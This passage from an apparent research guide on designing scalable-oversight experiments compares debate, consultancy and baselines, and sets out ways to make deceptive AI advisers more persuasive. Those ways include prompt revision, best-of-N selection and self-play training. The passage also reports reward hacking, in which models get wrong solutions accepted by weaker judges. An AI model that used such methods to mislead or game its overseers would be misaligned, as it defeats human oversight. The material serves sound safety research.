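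The threshold of trust that Miller and colleagues hoped to measure depends heavily on the opponent, so thresholds from two experiments are comparable only if the players have similar chances of winning without advice. To detect blind trust, they suggested tracking the player's own estimate of the chance of winning and comparing it with whether the advice changed the move. They also suggested a version of the board game Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score. A losing player then still has a reason to be careful, because they could lose by more.

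A team with time for both versions should use the same overseers and advisers in each. A team with time for only one might choose an opponent equal to A, as Miller and colleagues proposed. A win is then 1.8 to 1 evidence that the advice is useful, and a loss is equally strong evidence that it is harmful. Five straight wins or five straight losses bring the ratio to just under 20 to 1. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which effect to expect, but a team with one main question would learn more from an opponent suited to that question.

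All these figures assume that B's rating is right. If a team believes that B is 200 points stronger than A, but the two are equal, a win is worth 1.8 to 1, not 3.2 to 1. Ratings from different websites are not interchangeable, so the safest check is for A and B to play each other without advice. One reader of Zane's proposal recommended about nine fast games, which would take about as long as one slow game and give much more information. The reader also wanted more games at the end, in case A had improved during the experiment.

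B's style of play matters too. A reader of the second game's report observed that most chess programs do not set traps, so the liars have to talk A into an outright mistake instead of letting A fall into a trap. Weak programs also make errors that a person of the same rating would not, such as giving away a pawn in the first game, and these errors produce unearned wins. Miller and colleagues added that B should not be trained against players who have advisers, because the game would be harder to interpret if B expected bad advice.

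Many oversight tasks have no opponent, so the designer chooses the difficulty of the questions instead. On a question with two possible answers, an overseer who knows nothing is right half of the time, so a right answer can favour useful advice, or a wrong answer harm, by at most 2 to 1. With four possible answers, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a right answer can favour useful advice by up to 4 to 1. To look for harm, the designer should include questions that overseers usually get right on their own.

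A reader asked why Zane had not used poker or backgammon, whose hidden information or dice might make them more like real decisions. Another reader answered that a competent backgammon player can beat an expert, which makes it hard to find three levels of player where each reliably beats the one below. Beginners also learn backgammon faster than chess, so A might catch up during a long series.

### Whole games and single positions

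A whole game takes hours and gives one result, and most of its moves matter little. Timing accounted for nearly all of the gain in Keren's engine games, and an adversary has a similar reason to wait for the few positions where a bad move decides the game. Richard Willis, a chess player who read Zane's proposal, pointed out that the adversaries might lie on only three moves in a game, and suggested testing overseers on single difficult positions.

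Zane saw the appeal of single positions but thought whole games were more realistic because they include long stretches of honest advice. A deceptive AI might well present a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws. When advisers disagree about a single position, the overseer knows that someone is misleading them, but in a whole game the overseer also has to work out when the lie comes, and an adversary can build trust before telling it.

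Whole games also give the overseer feedback. Alex could see that the pawn advance at move 17 had turned out badly and remember who had suggested it. One reader preferred single moves partly because people may not find out in time whether an AI's advice was good, which makes this feedback unrepresentative. Feedback belongs in an experiment that models someone who uses an AI system every day and sees many of its suggestions succeed or fail, but not in one that models someone approving a single irreversible plan.

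In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane says a suitable position should have one move that is strictly better than all the others, ideally by enough to decide the game. The move's advantage should be mostly strategic, because a player can often check a short forced sequence of captures. Advisers rated about 2000 should nearly always find the move, and a weaker player should have no chance of finding it. Zane would accept a few positions with forced solutions, as long as nobody told the overseer which they were.

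Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tested LessWrong readers on two chess positions, writing the arguments for both sides himself. In the first, readers saw a finished debate between two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive, about which of two queen moves Black should play. Three of the five readers who answered chose the worse move, including the two strongest players (rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and 1900 on Chess.com). A reader rated about 1400 on Chess.com leaned towards the correct side of the debate because the other AI had not discussed all of the opponent's replies.

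These answers are weak evidence of how well the readers can detect deception, because the position was a poor choice. Both moves left Black better off, and Willis admitted that the difference between them was not large, so a strong player could reasonably prefer the worse move without being fooled. The debate also depended on long sequences of moves that several readers could not follow.

The fifth reader found the right move without relying on the debate. The worse move looked more natural, so this reader guessed that Willis had thought of it himself and that an engine had then shown him the better one. The reader was only 60% confident, but pointed out that if the guess was correct, it would spoil the experiment. Whoever selects the positions should check whether people can guess the answers from how the positions were selected, for instance by asking some people to choose a move without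 reading any arguments.

The second position had a much clearer answer. White had two candidate moves, each defended by an AI that readers could question. According to a chess engine, White would be ahead by the equivalent of two pawns after the right move and behind by two after the wrong one. A reader rated about 1450 questioned both AIs at length. He pretended he would ignore them and asked each to compare two other moves, but Willis, who was playing both AIs, recognised the bluff.

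The reader chose the wrong move with 75% confidence. Under the logarithmic score from the science fiction debates, without the penalty for extra rounds, he would get −2, while someone who had learned nothing and said 50% would get −1. He had accepted the deceptive AI's claim that the reply refuting his move was harmless, so he never asked the truthful AI about it. Before learning the answer, he thought more time could raise his confidence to about 85%. Afterwards, he said he had been far too confident and would never have found the refutation in a real game.

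One reader in one position cannot show how often this happens, but the case is a clearer example of deception than the loss in the second chess game. The reader had no time limit, understood the notation and could ask as many questions as he liked. The engine's evaluation confirms that he chose wrong. A record of his confidence before he questioned the AIs would have shown whether the questioning misled him.

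Single positions can also provide more evidence per hour. Readers who reported their time on Willis's first position spent between 10 and 25 minutes, so even at 25 minutes each, an overseer could answer six positions in the two and a half hours that the first chess game took. Suppose a good method makes overseers right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and a useless one leaves them at 50%. A right answer counts 1.6 to 1 for the method and a wrong one 2.5 to 1 against it. Five right answers and one wrong multiply to about 4.2 to 1 for the method, which is slightly stronger evidence than a win against the strong B. The advantage is larger if each position takes 10 minutes, but smaller if the positions are so similar that one misunderstanding causes several wrong answers.

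Finding enough good positions is easier than it was in 2023. The research group Epoch AI builds puzzle sets that test AI models without advisers. For *Mystery Game Puzzles*, it plays random games of an undisclosed board game or similar contest to the middle and keeps only the positions with a single best next move.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* needed a second version in October 2026, after an outside audit pointed out errors. Epoch AI also excluded one puzzle from a human player's results because the player had accidentally seen an engine's solution. For an oversight experiment, each puzzle would also need a best move worth much more than the one the adversary defends, and a solution that the overseer cannot simply calculate.

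A designer can keep some advantages of whole games by starting from a critical position and letting the overseer play ten or fifteen moves with the same advisers. The adversary can still choose when to lie, and an engine can score the final position, so a blunder by B at the end need not decide the result.

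## Choosing the comparison conditions

An overseer who is right 60% of the time against a deceptive adviser may have been misled, faced a task that was too hard with any help, or ignored the advice. Researchers can use comparison conditions to distinguish these explanations.

### No advice and honest advice only

In each of three hypothetical experiments on questions with two possible answers, overseers who hear one honest adviser and one adversary are right 60% of the time.

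| Experiment | No advice | Honest advice only | Honest and deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 61% | 60% |

In experiment A the overseers would have done better without any advice, so the deception harmed them. In B they did slightly better than they would have alone, but the adversary removed 30 of the 35 points that honest advice would have added. In C even honest advice barely helped, so the task was too hard, or the advisers too poor at explaining it, for deception to make much difference. A team needs the no-advice condition to tell A from B and the honest-advice condition to tell B from C.

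The second chess game of 2023 had no honest condition, so nobody knows whether Max, the beginner, could have beaten the program with honest advice.

Removing the adversary halves the amount of advice, so replacing it with a second honest adviser is better. Overseers should still hear that an adviser may be lying, because people who know that every adviser is honest can just follow the advice. Overseers who get no advice need the same time and tools as everyone else.

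The no-advice condition is too easy to beat when the adviser's advantage is a text that the overseer cannot see. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that an overseer who reads a debate about a hidden text also learns some of what is in it. Results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) suggest that this matters. The study used weaker language models as overseers and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When only the advisers could see an article, debate beat no advice for every overseer except the weakest. When the overseer could see everything, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little compared with no advice, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest overseer perform worse. To measure how much of a gain comes from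 the arguments, a designer could show some overseers only the quotations used in the debate.

### An expert ceiling

Kenton and colleagues also gave overseers the full article and no advisers. Every overseer model did better with the article than with a debate. A ceiling condition like this shows that the questions are sound and that the overseer can recognise the right answer when it has all the evidence. On tasks that need expertise, researchers have to measure the ceiling with actual experts.

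With a floor and a ceiling, a team can report how much of the gap a method closes:

(score with the method − score with no advice) / (ceiling − score with no advice).

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one person with the model closed 63% of the gap to experts on the timed reading questions (28.2 of 44.9 points) and 55% on the exam questions (18.2 of 32.8 points). The raw gains differ more than these percentages because the gap was larger on the reading questions.

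### Deference and the adviser's own accuracy

An overseer can also score well just by agreeing with a good adviser, so designers should calculate a deference score, which is what overseers would get by accepting every answer the adviser defends. They should also measure the adviser's own accuracy, meaning how often it is right when asked directly, with no assigned side to defend.

The deference score and the adviser's own accuracy are the same if the adviser always defends the answer it gives when asked directly, but they differ when researchers assign the answers. An adviser that is right about 90% of questions but has to defend the wrong answer half of the time has a deference score of 50%. In an adversarial experiment, the adviser's own accuracy also helps researchers distinguish deception from error. If the adviser did not know the right answer, its bad advice may have been an ordinary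 mistake, and the experiment did not test deception.

Sudhir and colleagues show that, without a deference score, a protocol with no oversight can score best. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the adviser picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would beat any method with a weak overseer on accuracy.

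### The dispute over consultancy

When the adviser is assigned answers to defend and half of them are wrong, the experimenter gets equal amounts of data on true and false advice. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, only a tenth of the questions would show how overseers react to a wrong answer.

However, the equal split also makes it easy for debate to outperform a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues found that overseers did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task, but they note that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Sudhir and colleagues argue that the result shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

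Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of true arguments and 60% of false ones. If the experimenter assigns the adviser the true answer half the time and a false one otherwise, the overseer is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of cases. If the adviser chooses its own answers and is right 85% of the time, the overseer is right in 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 82.5% of cases. The overseer is equally good at spotting false arguments in both conditions, but a debate with 75% accuracy would do better than the first and worse than the second.

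Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should normally let the adviser choose which side to defend, even if it may be scheming against its overseers. The proposal depends on training the adviser with a reward equal to the probability that the overseer gives to the chosen side after hearing the adviser defend it. An adviser that maximises this reward will defend the true answer whenever the best argument for it is more convincing than the best argument for the false answer, whatever the adviser would like people to believe. After training, the side it picks serves as the final answer.

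Roger also described a case where open consultancy beats debate. Suppose c_T varies randomly from question to question around an average of ε, and c_F around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. An adviser that cannot predict the variation does best by always defending the truth, so open consultancy always gives the right answer. In a debate, the overseer picks the more convincing argument, which is the true one with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate gives the right answer only 56% of the time.

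The calculation assumes that hearing the two arguments together does not change how convincing either is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. Akbir Khan, the first author of a 2024 study of debate between language models, objected to this assumption. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one might accept it. Khan said debate works because the judge can compare the two. Khan added that if the false argument is more convincing, a scheming adviser will choose it every time, so assigned consultancy would do better than open consultancy. Roger's post had already said that anyone who knew a question was like this should guess instead of consulting an AI. Roger replied that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but that only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

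A researcher who worked on the earlier debate and consultancy experiments defended the equal split in a comment on Roger's post. The commenter said the experiments were meant to measure how much useful information each method gives the overseer, and that nobody had meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers. This information is easiest to measure if the overseer starts with none. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, overseers can score 90% under any method by deferring, which hides the differences between methods. The commenter also thought that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which the model likewise chooses its answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but still thought that people asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

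Both sides have a point, and Kenton and colleagues' open conditions show why overall accuracy can't settle the disagreement. On questions with a hidden article, their adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time. Overseers were more accurate on these questions in open consultancy than in open debate, where a second model opposed the adviser's choice. But in open consultancy they were about equally likely to follow the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they noticed wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

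The team did not train the adviser to be convincing, so this was not a full test of Roger's proposal. They also created the open conditions by selecting from transcripts with assigned answers. Questions that an adviser gets wrong are probably harder than average, which may explain some of the overseers' failures.

Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with a measure of how much better an adviser does by telling the truth, the agent score difference:

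ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the probability that the overseer gives the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the overseer gives the false answer after an adviser has argued for it. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero, since the overseer believes truth and lies equally. A negative ASD would mean that an adviser is more likely to persuade the overseer by lying than by telling the truth.

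A small demonstration with 100 school maths problems and GPT-4o mini as the overseer used a variant of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, no advice 1.2, and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. A single one-sided argument, with no chance for the overseer to ask questions, scored 1.2. Questioning the adviser seems to have made this overseer easier to mislead. The overseer did well on these problems without help, so the experiment provides little evidence about large skill gaps. The measure also shows what training would reward, not how accurate people using the method would be.

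### An adviser who is usually right

Suppose an adviser is right with probability a, and the overseer rejects a fraction r_F of its wrong answers and r_T of its right ones. On a question with two options, the overseer gains (1 − a)·r_F compared with always deferring, and loses a·r_T. The overseer therefore beats deference only if

r_F / r_T > a / (1 − a).

If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the overseer has to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the factor is nine, and at 99% it is ninety-nine.

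Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI was right on 75% of the questions and participants knew it was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and then answered again. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

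Participants began at 55% accuracy. After talking to the model they reached 69%, or 73% if they had read both arguments. The model looks helpful compared with their first answers, but 69% is significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring to it, and 73% is no better than deferring.

Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly. Of the 192 participants, 72 got that question right, so r_F was 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% then implies that r_T was about 18%. The ratio is therefore 2.1, well short of three. Even that ratio overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments made participants more accurate when the model had originally answered wrongly.

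Recchia and colleagues call this study preliminary in the version of their paper published at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026. For their main study they hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 generated to help them check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, not a significant difference.

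After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. One who answered wrongly wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The lists of suggestions were also mediocre. On the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

Ten more people did the research with no AI advice, and they too scored 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than all 106 participants who had advice. Among participants without the list, average confidence in the right answer rose from the equivalent of 53% before they saw the AI's answer to 79% at the end. The no-advice group's score suggests that online research, rather than the AI's advice, could account for this rise. But the researchers did not assign the ten at random, and with so few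 people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried. They recommend open consultancy as a baseline. When they wrote, they knew of no published test with human overseers and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Overseers who start with opinions

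Most of these participants had no strong views about Lojban or the law of evidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after three rounds with GPT-4o as the adviser, they judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. The first answer in each session serves as the no-advice condition for that session.

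Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies with assigned positions. People with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. Consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. Sceptics improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not statistically significant.

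Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancy sessions by whether the overseer and the adviser started out right:

| Overseer's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Overseer right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The paper suggests that people often resist an adviser who disagrees with them. But advisers who defended a falsehood talked overseers out of a right answer about half the time, so strong opinions gave little protection.

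These figures also show how much the consultancy result depends on the equal split. Overall, the overseers accepted 84% of right positions and 63% of wrong ones. If they had reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would have scored 72%, slightly better than with debate. Consultancy would overtake debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. In practice, overseers might trust such an adviser more, and it would probably be wrong mostly on the harder claims.

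If the adversary always lied, the same rates would give an accuracy of only 37%. Accuracy with debate would stay at 70%, because one side of every debate already defends the false answer. For adversarial oversight, this is a better argument for debate than its ten-point lead over consultancy. If a team reports separately how often overseers accept true and false advice, readers can make this calculation for any level of adviser honesty.

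### A ladder of baselines

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with increasingly strong baselines. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, the judge, had to say whether the solution was right. In the weakest baseline, the judge tried to solve the problem itself, which measures difficulty. In the next, it saw only the proposed solution. In open consultancy, the main baseline, it also read the stronger model's defence of that solution. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

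Most of the solutions to the programming problems were right, so a weak model could have scored well on accuracy by accepting everything. For this reason the team used macro-F1. For one class of solutions, such as the wrong ones, let TP be the number that the overseer correctly puts in the class, FP the number it puts there by mistake, and FN the number it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

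and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for the right solutions and F1 for the wrong ones.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. An overseer that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for the right solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another overseer catches 15 of the 25 wrong solutions but also rejects 15 right ones. Its accuracy is also 75%, but its macro-F1 is 0.69. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to both classes, so it does not show which overseer is better when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

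| Adviser and critic | Overseer | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

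In the three pairings with clear gains, the overseer accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to whether the critic judged solutions better than the overseer could alone, and whether the overseer checked what the critic said.

Further conditions helped explain why debate did better. Debate gives the overseer the work of two models, so one condition added a second independent consultant to test whether the gain came from the extra computation. On the programming problems, this still did worse than debate. Another version stopped after the critic's first assessment and did as well as the full debate, so the later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

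These gains meet Roger's challenge for some pairs of models, but not yet for human overseers. Also, no one instructed the advisers to deceive. Their wrong solutions were honest mistakes, which a critic may find easier to expose than errors a capable adversary chose because they are hard to see.

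## Making the adversary strong enough and checking that it is

An adviser told to deceive may be bad at deceiving. Michael and colleagues found this in 2023 when they replaced the human advisers in their science fiction experiment with GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, overseers were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled overseers in 40% of sessions, about three times as often as GPT-4.

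The likely reason is that overseers could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or get it to produce good arguments for the other answer, and then knew it was being deceptive. When it was honest, they found no such clear sign, so some doubt remained.

The human adversaries were much better prepared. The 19 participants, who served as both advisers and overseers, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Advisers earned scores on the same logarithmic scale as overseers, based on the final probability the overseer gave their answer, but with no penalty for extra rounds. Separate leaderboards ranked people as overseers, honest advisers and liars. Everyone saw the correct answer after each session, so the liars could learn what worked. A single adviser could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so both formats allowed the same amount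 of argument per round. Overseers saw the debaters' statements only when both were ready, because liars often took longer to write.

| Advisers | Sessions | Overseers right |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, debating | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4, debating | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% |

Debate had a significant ten-point lead with human advisers, but the GPT-4 results alone would suggest that debate adds nothing. The GPT-4 accuracies do not differ significantly from each other or from the human ones, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4 was a worse adversary. The rates of deception are better evidence, since human advisers fooled 40% of overseers and GPT-4 fooled 13%. That gap is roughly three standard errors if about half of the single advisers in each group were lying.

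### Why an AI adversary may underperform

AI companies train their models to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues suspected that this was part of GPT-4's problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The team reduced this by revising the prompts and choosing wrong answers that were plausible enough that the models would not refuse to defend them. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one line of reasoning because they worried that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. If nobody reads the transcripts, a debate in which the adversary gave up looks like a win for the overseer.

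*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, but that their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons. A designer who judges an adversary by how good its arguments look could therefore overestimate how persuasive it is, and should instead count how many decisions it changes.

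GPT-4 was probably also poorly prepared. Michael and colleagues said that they might not have worked hard enough on its prompt, and it could not learn from one session to the next as the human advisers could. It also used evidence badly. When it was the only adviser, 26% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for people. A future model with its own reasons to deceive might have none of these handicaps, so beating a reluctant and unpractised model is weak evidence that overseers could beat that model.

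### Ways to strengthen the adversary

One remedy is to pay people for successful deception. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants an online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the chat partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for, and quiz takers earned money for being right.

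| Chat partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Paid human liars lowered that accuracy by about 8 points, and Claude lowered it by about 15. This reverses the 2023 result, but the human liars were ordinary online workers with no debating experience, so it does not show that Claude would have beaten the New York debaters.

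A designer can also have an AI adversary make many attempts and then use the best one. Khan and colleagues had each model write up to 32 versions of an argument. A second model, which had not read the story, picked the version it expected the overseer to find most persuasive. This worked better than having a model criticise and rewrite a single draft. It needs no further training, and it helped most where a model had been weakest. As the number of attempts grew, persuasiveness increased more for single advisers defending the wrong answer than for those defending the right one.

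Training the adviser against the overseer can strengthen it further. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a small Llama 3 model as the adviser and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the overseer. The adviser debated copies of itself and wrote two versions of each speech. Training then favoured the version that left the overseer more confident in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The adviser's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When a model was trained the same way to advise alone, without an opponent, the share of cases in which it convinced the overseer rose from 36% to about 50%.

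Before any of this, the team had to retrain the overseer on people's judgements from earlier experiments. The standard GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, even when the adviser had no training in persuasion, and even a weak adversary would look strong against an overseer that is so easily persuaded.

Tactics that an adversary learns against one overseer may not work on another. Arnesen and colleagues compared how often successive versions of their models won with the trained overseer and with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The two win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for single advisers. A designer who trains an adversary against a model should check that it can mislead people before using it in an experiment with them.

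Training can also undo an instruction to deceive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems for a reward that depended on a weaker model's verdict. Even models prompted to be misaligned gave more correct answers as training went on, presumably because correct answers were often the easiest way to win approval. To produce an adversary, the designer has to make the reward depend on the overseer being wrong, either by making the adviser defend a false answer or by rewarding it only for successful deception.

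### Human adversaries in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reason to doubt that skilled people are still the best available adversaries, as they seemed to be in 2023. In four preregistered studies with 6,923 participants, people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. In three of the studies, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

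| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was convincingly above the AI average.

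In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading would not help an overseer who has to decide straight after the conversation.

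The most useful result for oversight experiments is that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. People may therefore still be reasonable stand-ins for an AI in an experiment with short, slow turns, such as the 750-character turns in the science fiction debates, but they are poor stand-ins for an AI with no length limit. A team that tests its method with short turns should keep that limit when people use the method in practice.

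These studies measured persuasion on policy questions that had no correct answer, and no second adviser argued back. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, not to deceive. Skilled human liars might still do better on a factual question with an honest expert watching. But one finding suggests that overseers would struggle without that expert. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

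### When a stronger adviser helps the overseer

Making advisers more skilled tends to lower the overseer's accuracy when there is one adviser and raise it when two debate. In the science fiction experiment, replacing GPT-4 advisers with people lowered accuracy from 80% to 74% with a single adviser and raised it from 78% to 84% with debate. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI advisers of varying strength. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters raised the overseer's accuracy by 4 points, while training single advisers made no clear difference.

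With a single adviser, skill makes both true and false answers more convincing. Overseers accepted GPT-4's answer 74% of the time when it was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. They accepted human advisers' answers about 88% and 40% of the time, assuming half of the advisers were lying. People were more convincing than GPT-4 by 14 points when honest and 27 points when lying, so overseers did worse overall with people.

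In a debate, using more persuasive debaters strengthens the honest side as well as the deceptive one. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 AI debaters and gave each one separate Elo ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

When two equally skilled debaters face each other, the AI overseers' best accuracy of 76% corresponds to an Elo advantage of about 200 points for the right answer. Human overseers reached 88% with debate, which corresponds to about 350 points, and 78% with a single adviser.

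The formula also predicts how often the overseer is right if only the adversary improves. Suppose the right answer is worth 200 points. If the adversary is 200 points more skilled than the honest adviser, the two advantages cancel and the overseer is right half of the time. If the adversary is 400 points more skilled, the overseer is right only 24% of the time. The encouraging results all come from debates between equally skilled advisers, usually copies of one model, so a designer who strengthens only the adversary should not expect them to hold.

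A loss in a debate between weak advisers therefore doesn't show that debate fails, because the honest adviser may have argued badly. Michael and colleagues tagged this problem in nearly half of the human debates that overseers got wrong. A loss to a weak single adviser is much more worrying, since a stronger one would probably win more often.

It is unclear how far the trend in debate continues. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) improved debaters' prompts over 15 rounds of selection and also found that higher-rated debaters led to more accurate overseers, but it calls this relatively weak evidence about perfect play. Much of the other evidence comes from questions about stories the overseer can't read, where debaters can prove what the text says by quoting it. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, because liars could invent things more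 easily. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, overseers were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% when they read two advisers who never saw each other's arguments. Most of debate's benefit there came from hearing both sides, and little from one adviser exposing the other's lies.

In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model that submitted solutions without opposition learned to get wrong ones accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that received more reward when the overseer rejected the solution kept the overseer's judgements reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

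The overseer also matters. Carro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 as overseers with the same Claude Opus 4.5 debaters. They found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Checks to report with a win

A team that reports a win should also report how often the same adversary beats overseers who have neither the oversight method nor a warning. This shows whether the experiment can distinguish a method that works from one that doesn't, which is called assay sensitivity. If overseers without the method or a warning are still right 87% of the time, a win with the method is at most 1.15 times as likely if the method works as if it does nothing.

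Measuring the adversary's strength also requires a comparison with no advice. Claude's targets in the quiz chose the wrong answer about 45% of the time, but people working alone did so 30% of the time, so Claude's advice accounts for only about 15 percentage points. In the science fiction experiment, overseers who faced a lying person were right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. They knew that any adviser had an even chance of lying. A group without that warning would have shown whether the liars were unconvincing or the warning protected people.

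The check should also last as long as the main experiment, because an adversary that does well on the first question may be much weaker by the tenth. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people became harder to mislead.

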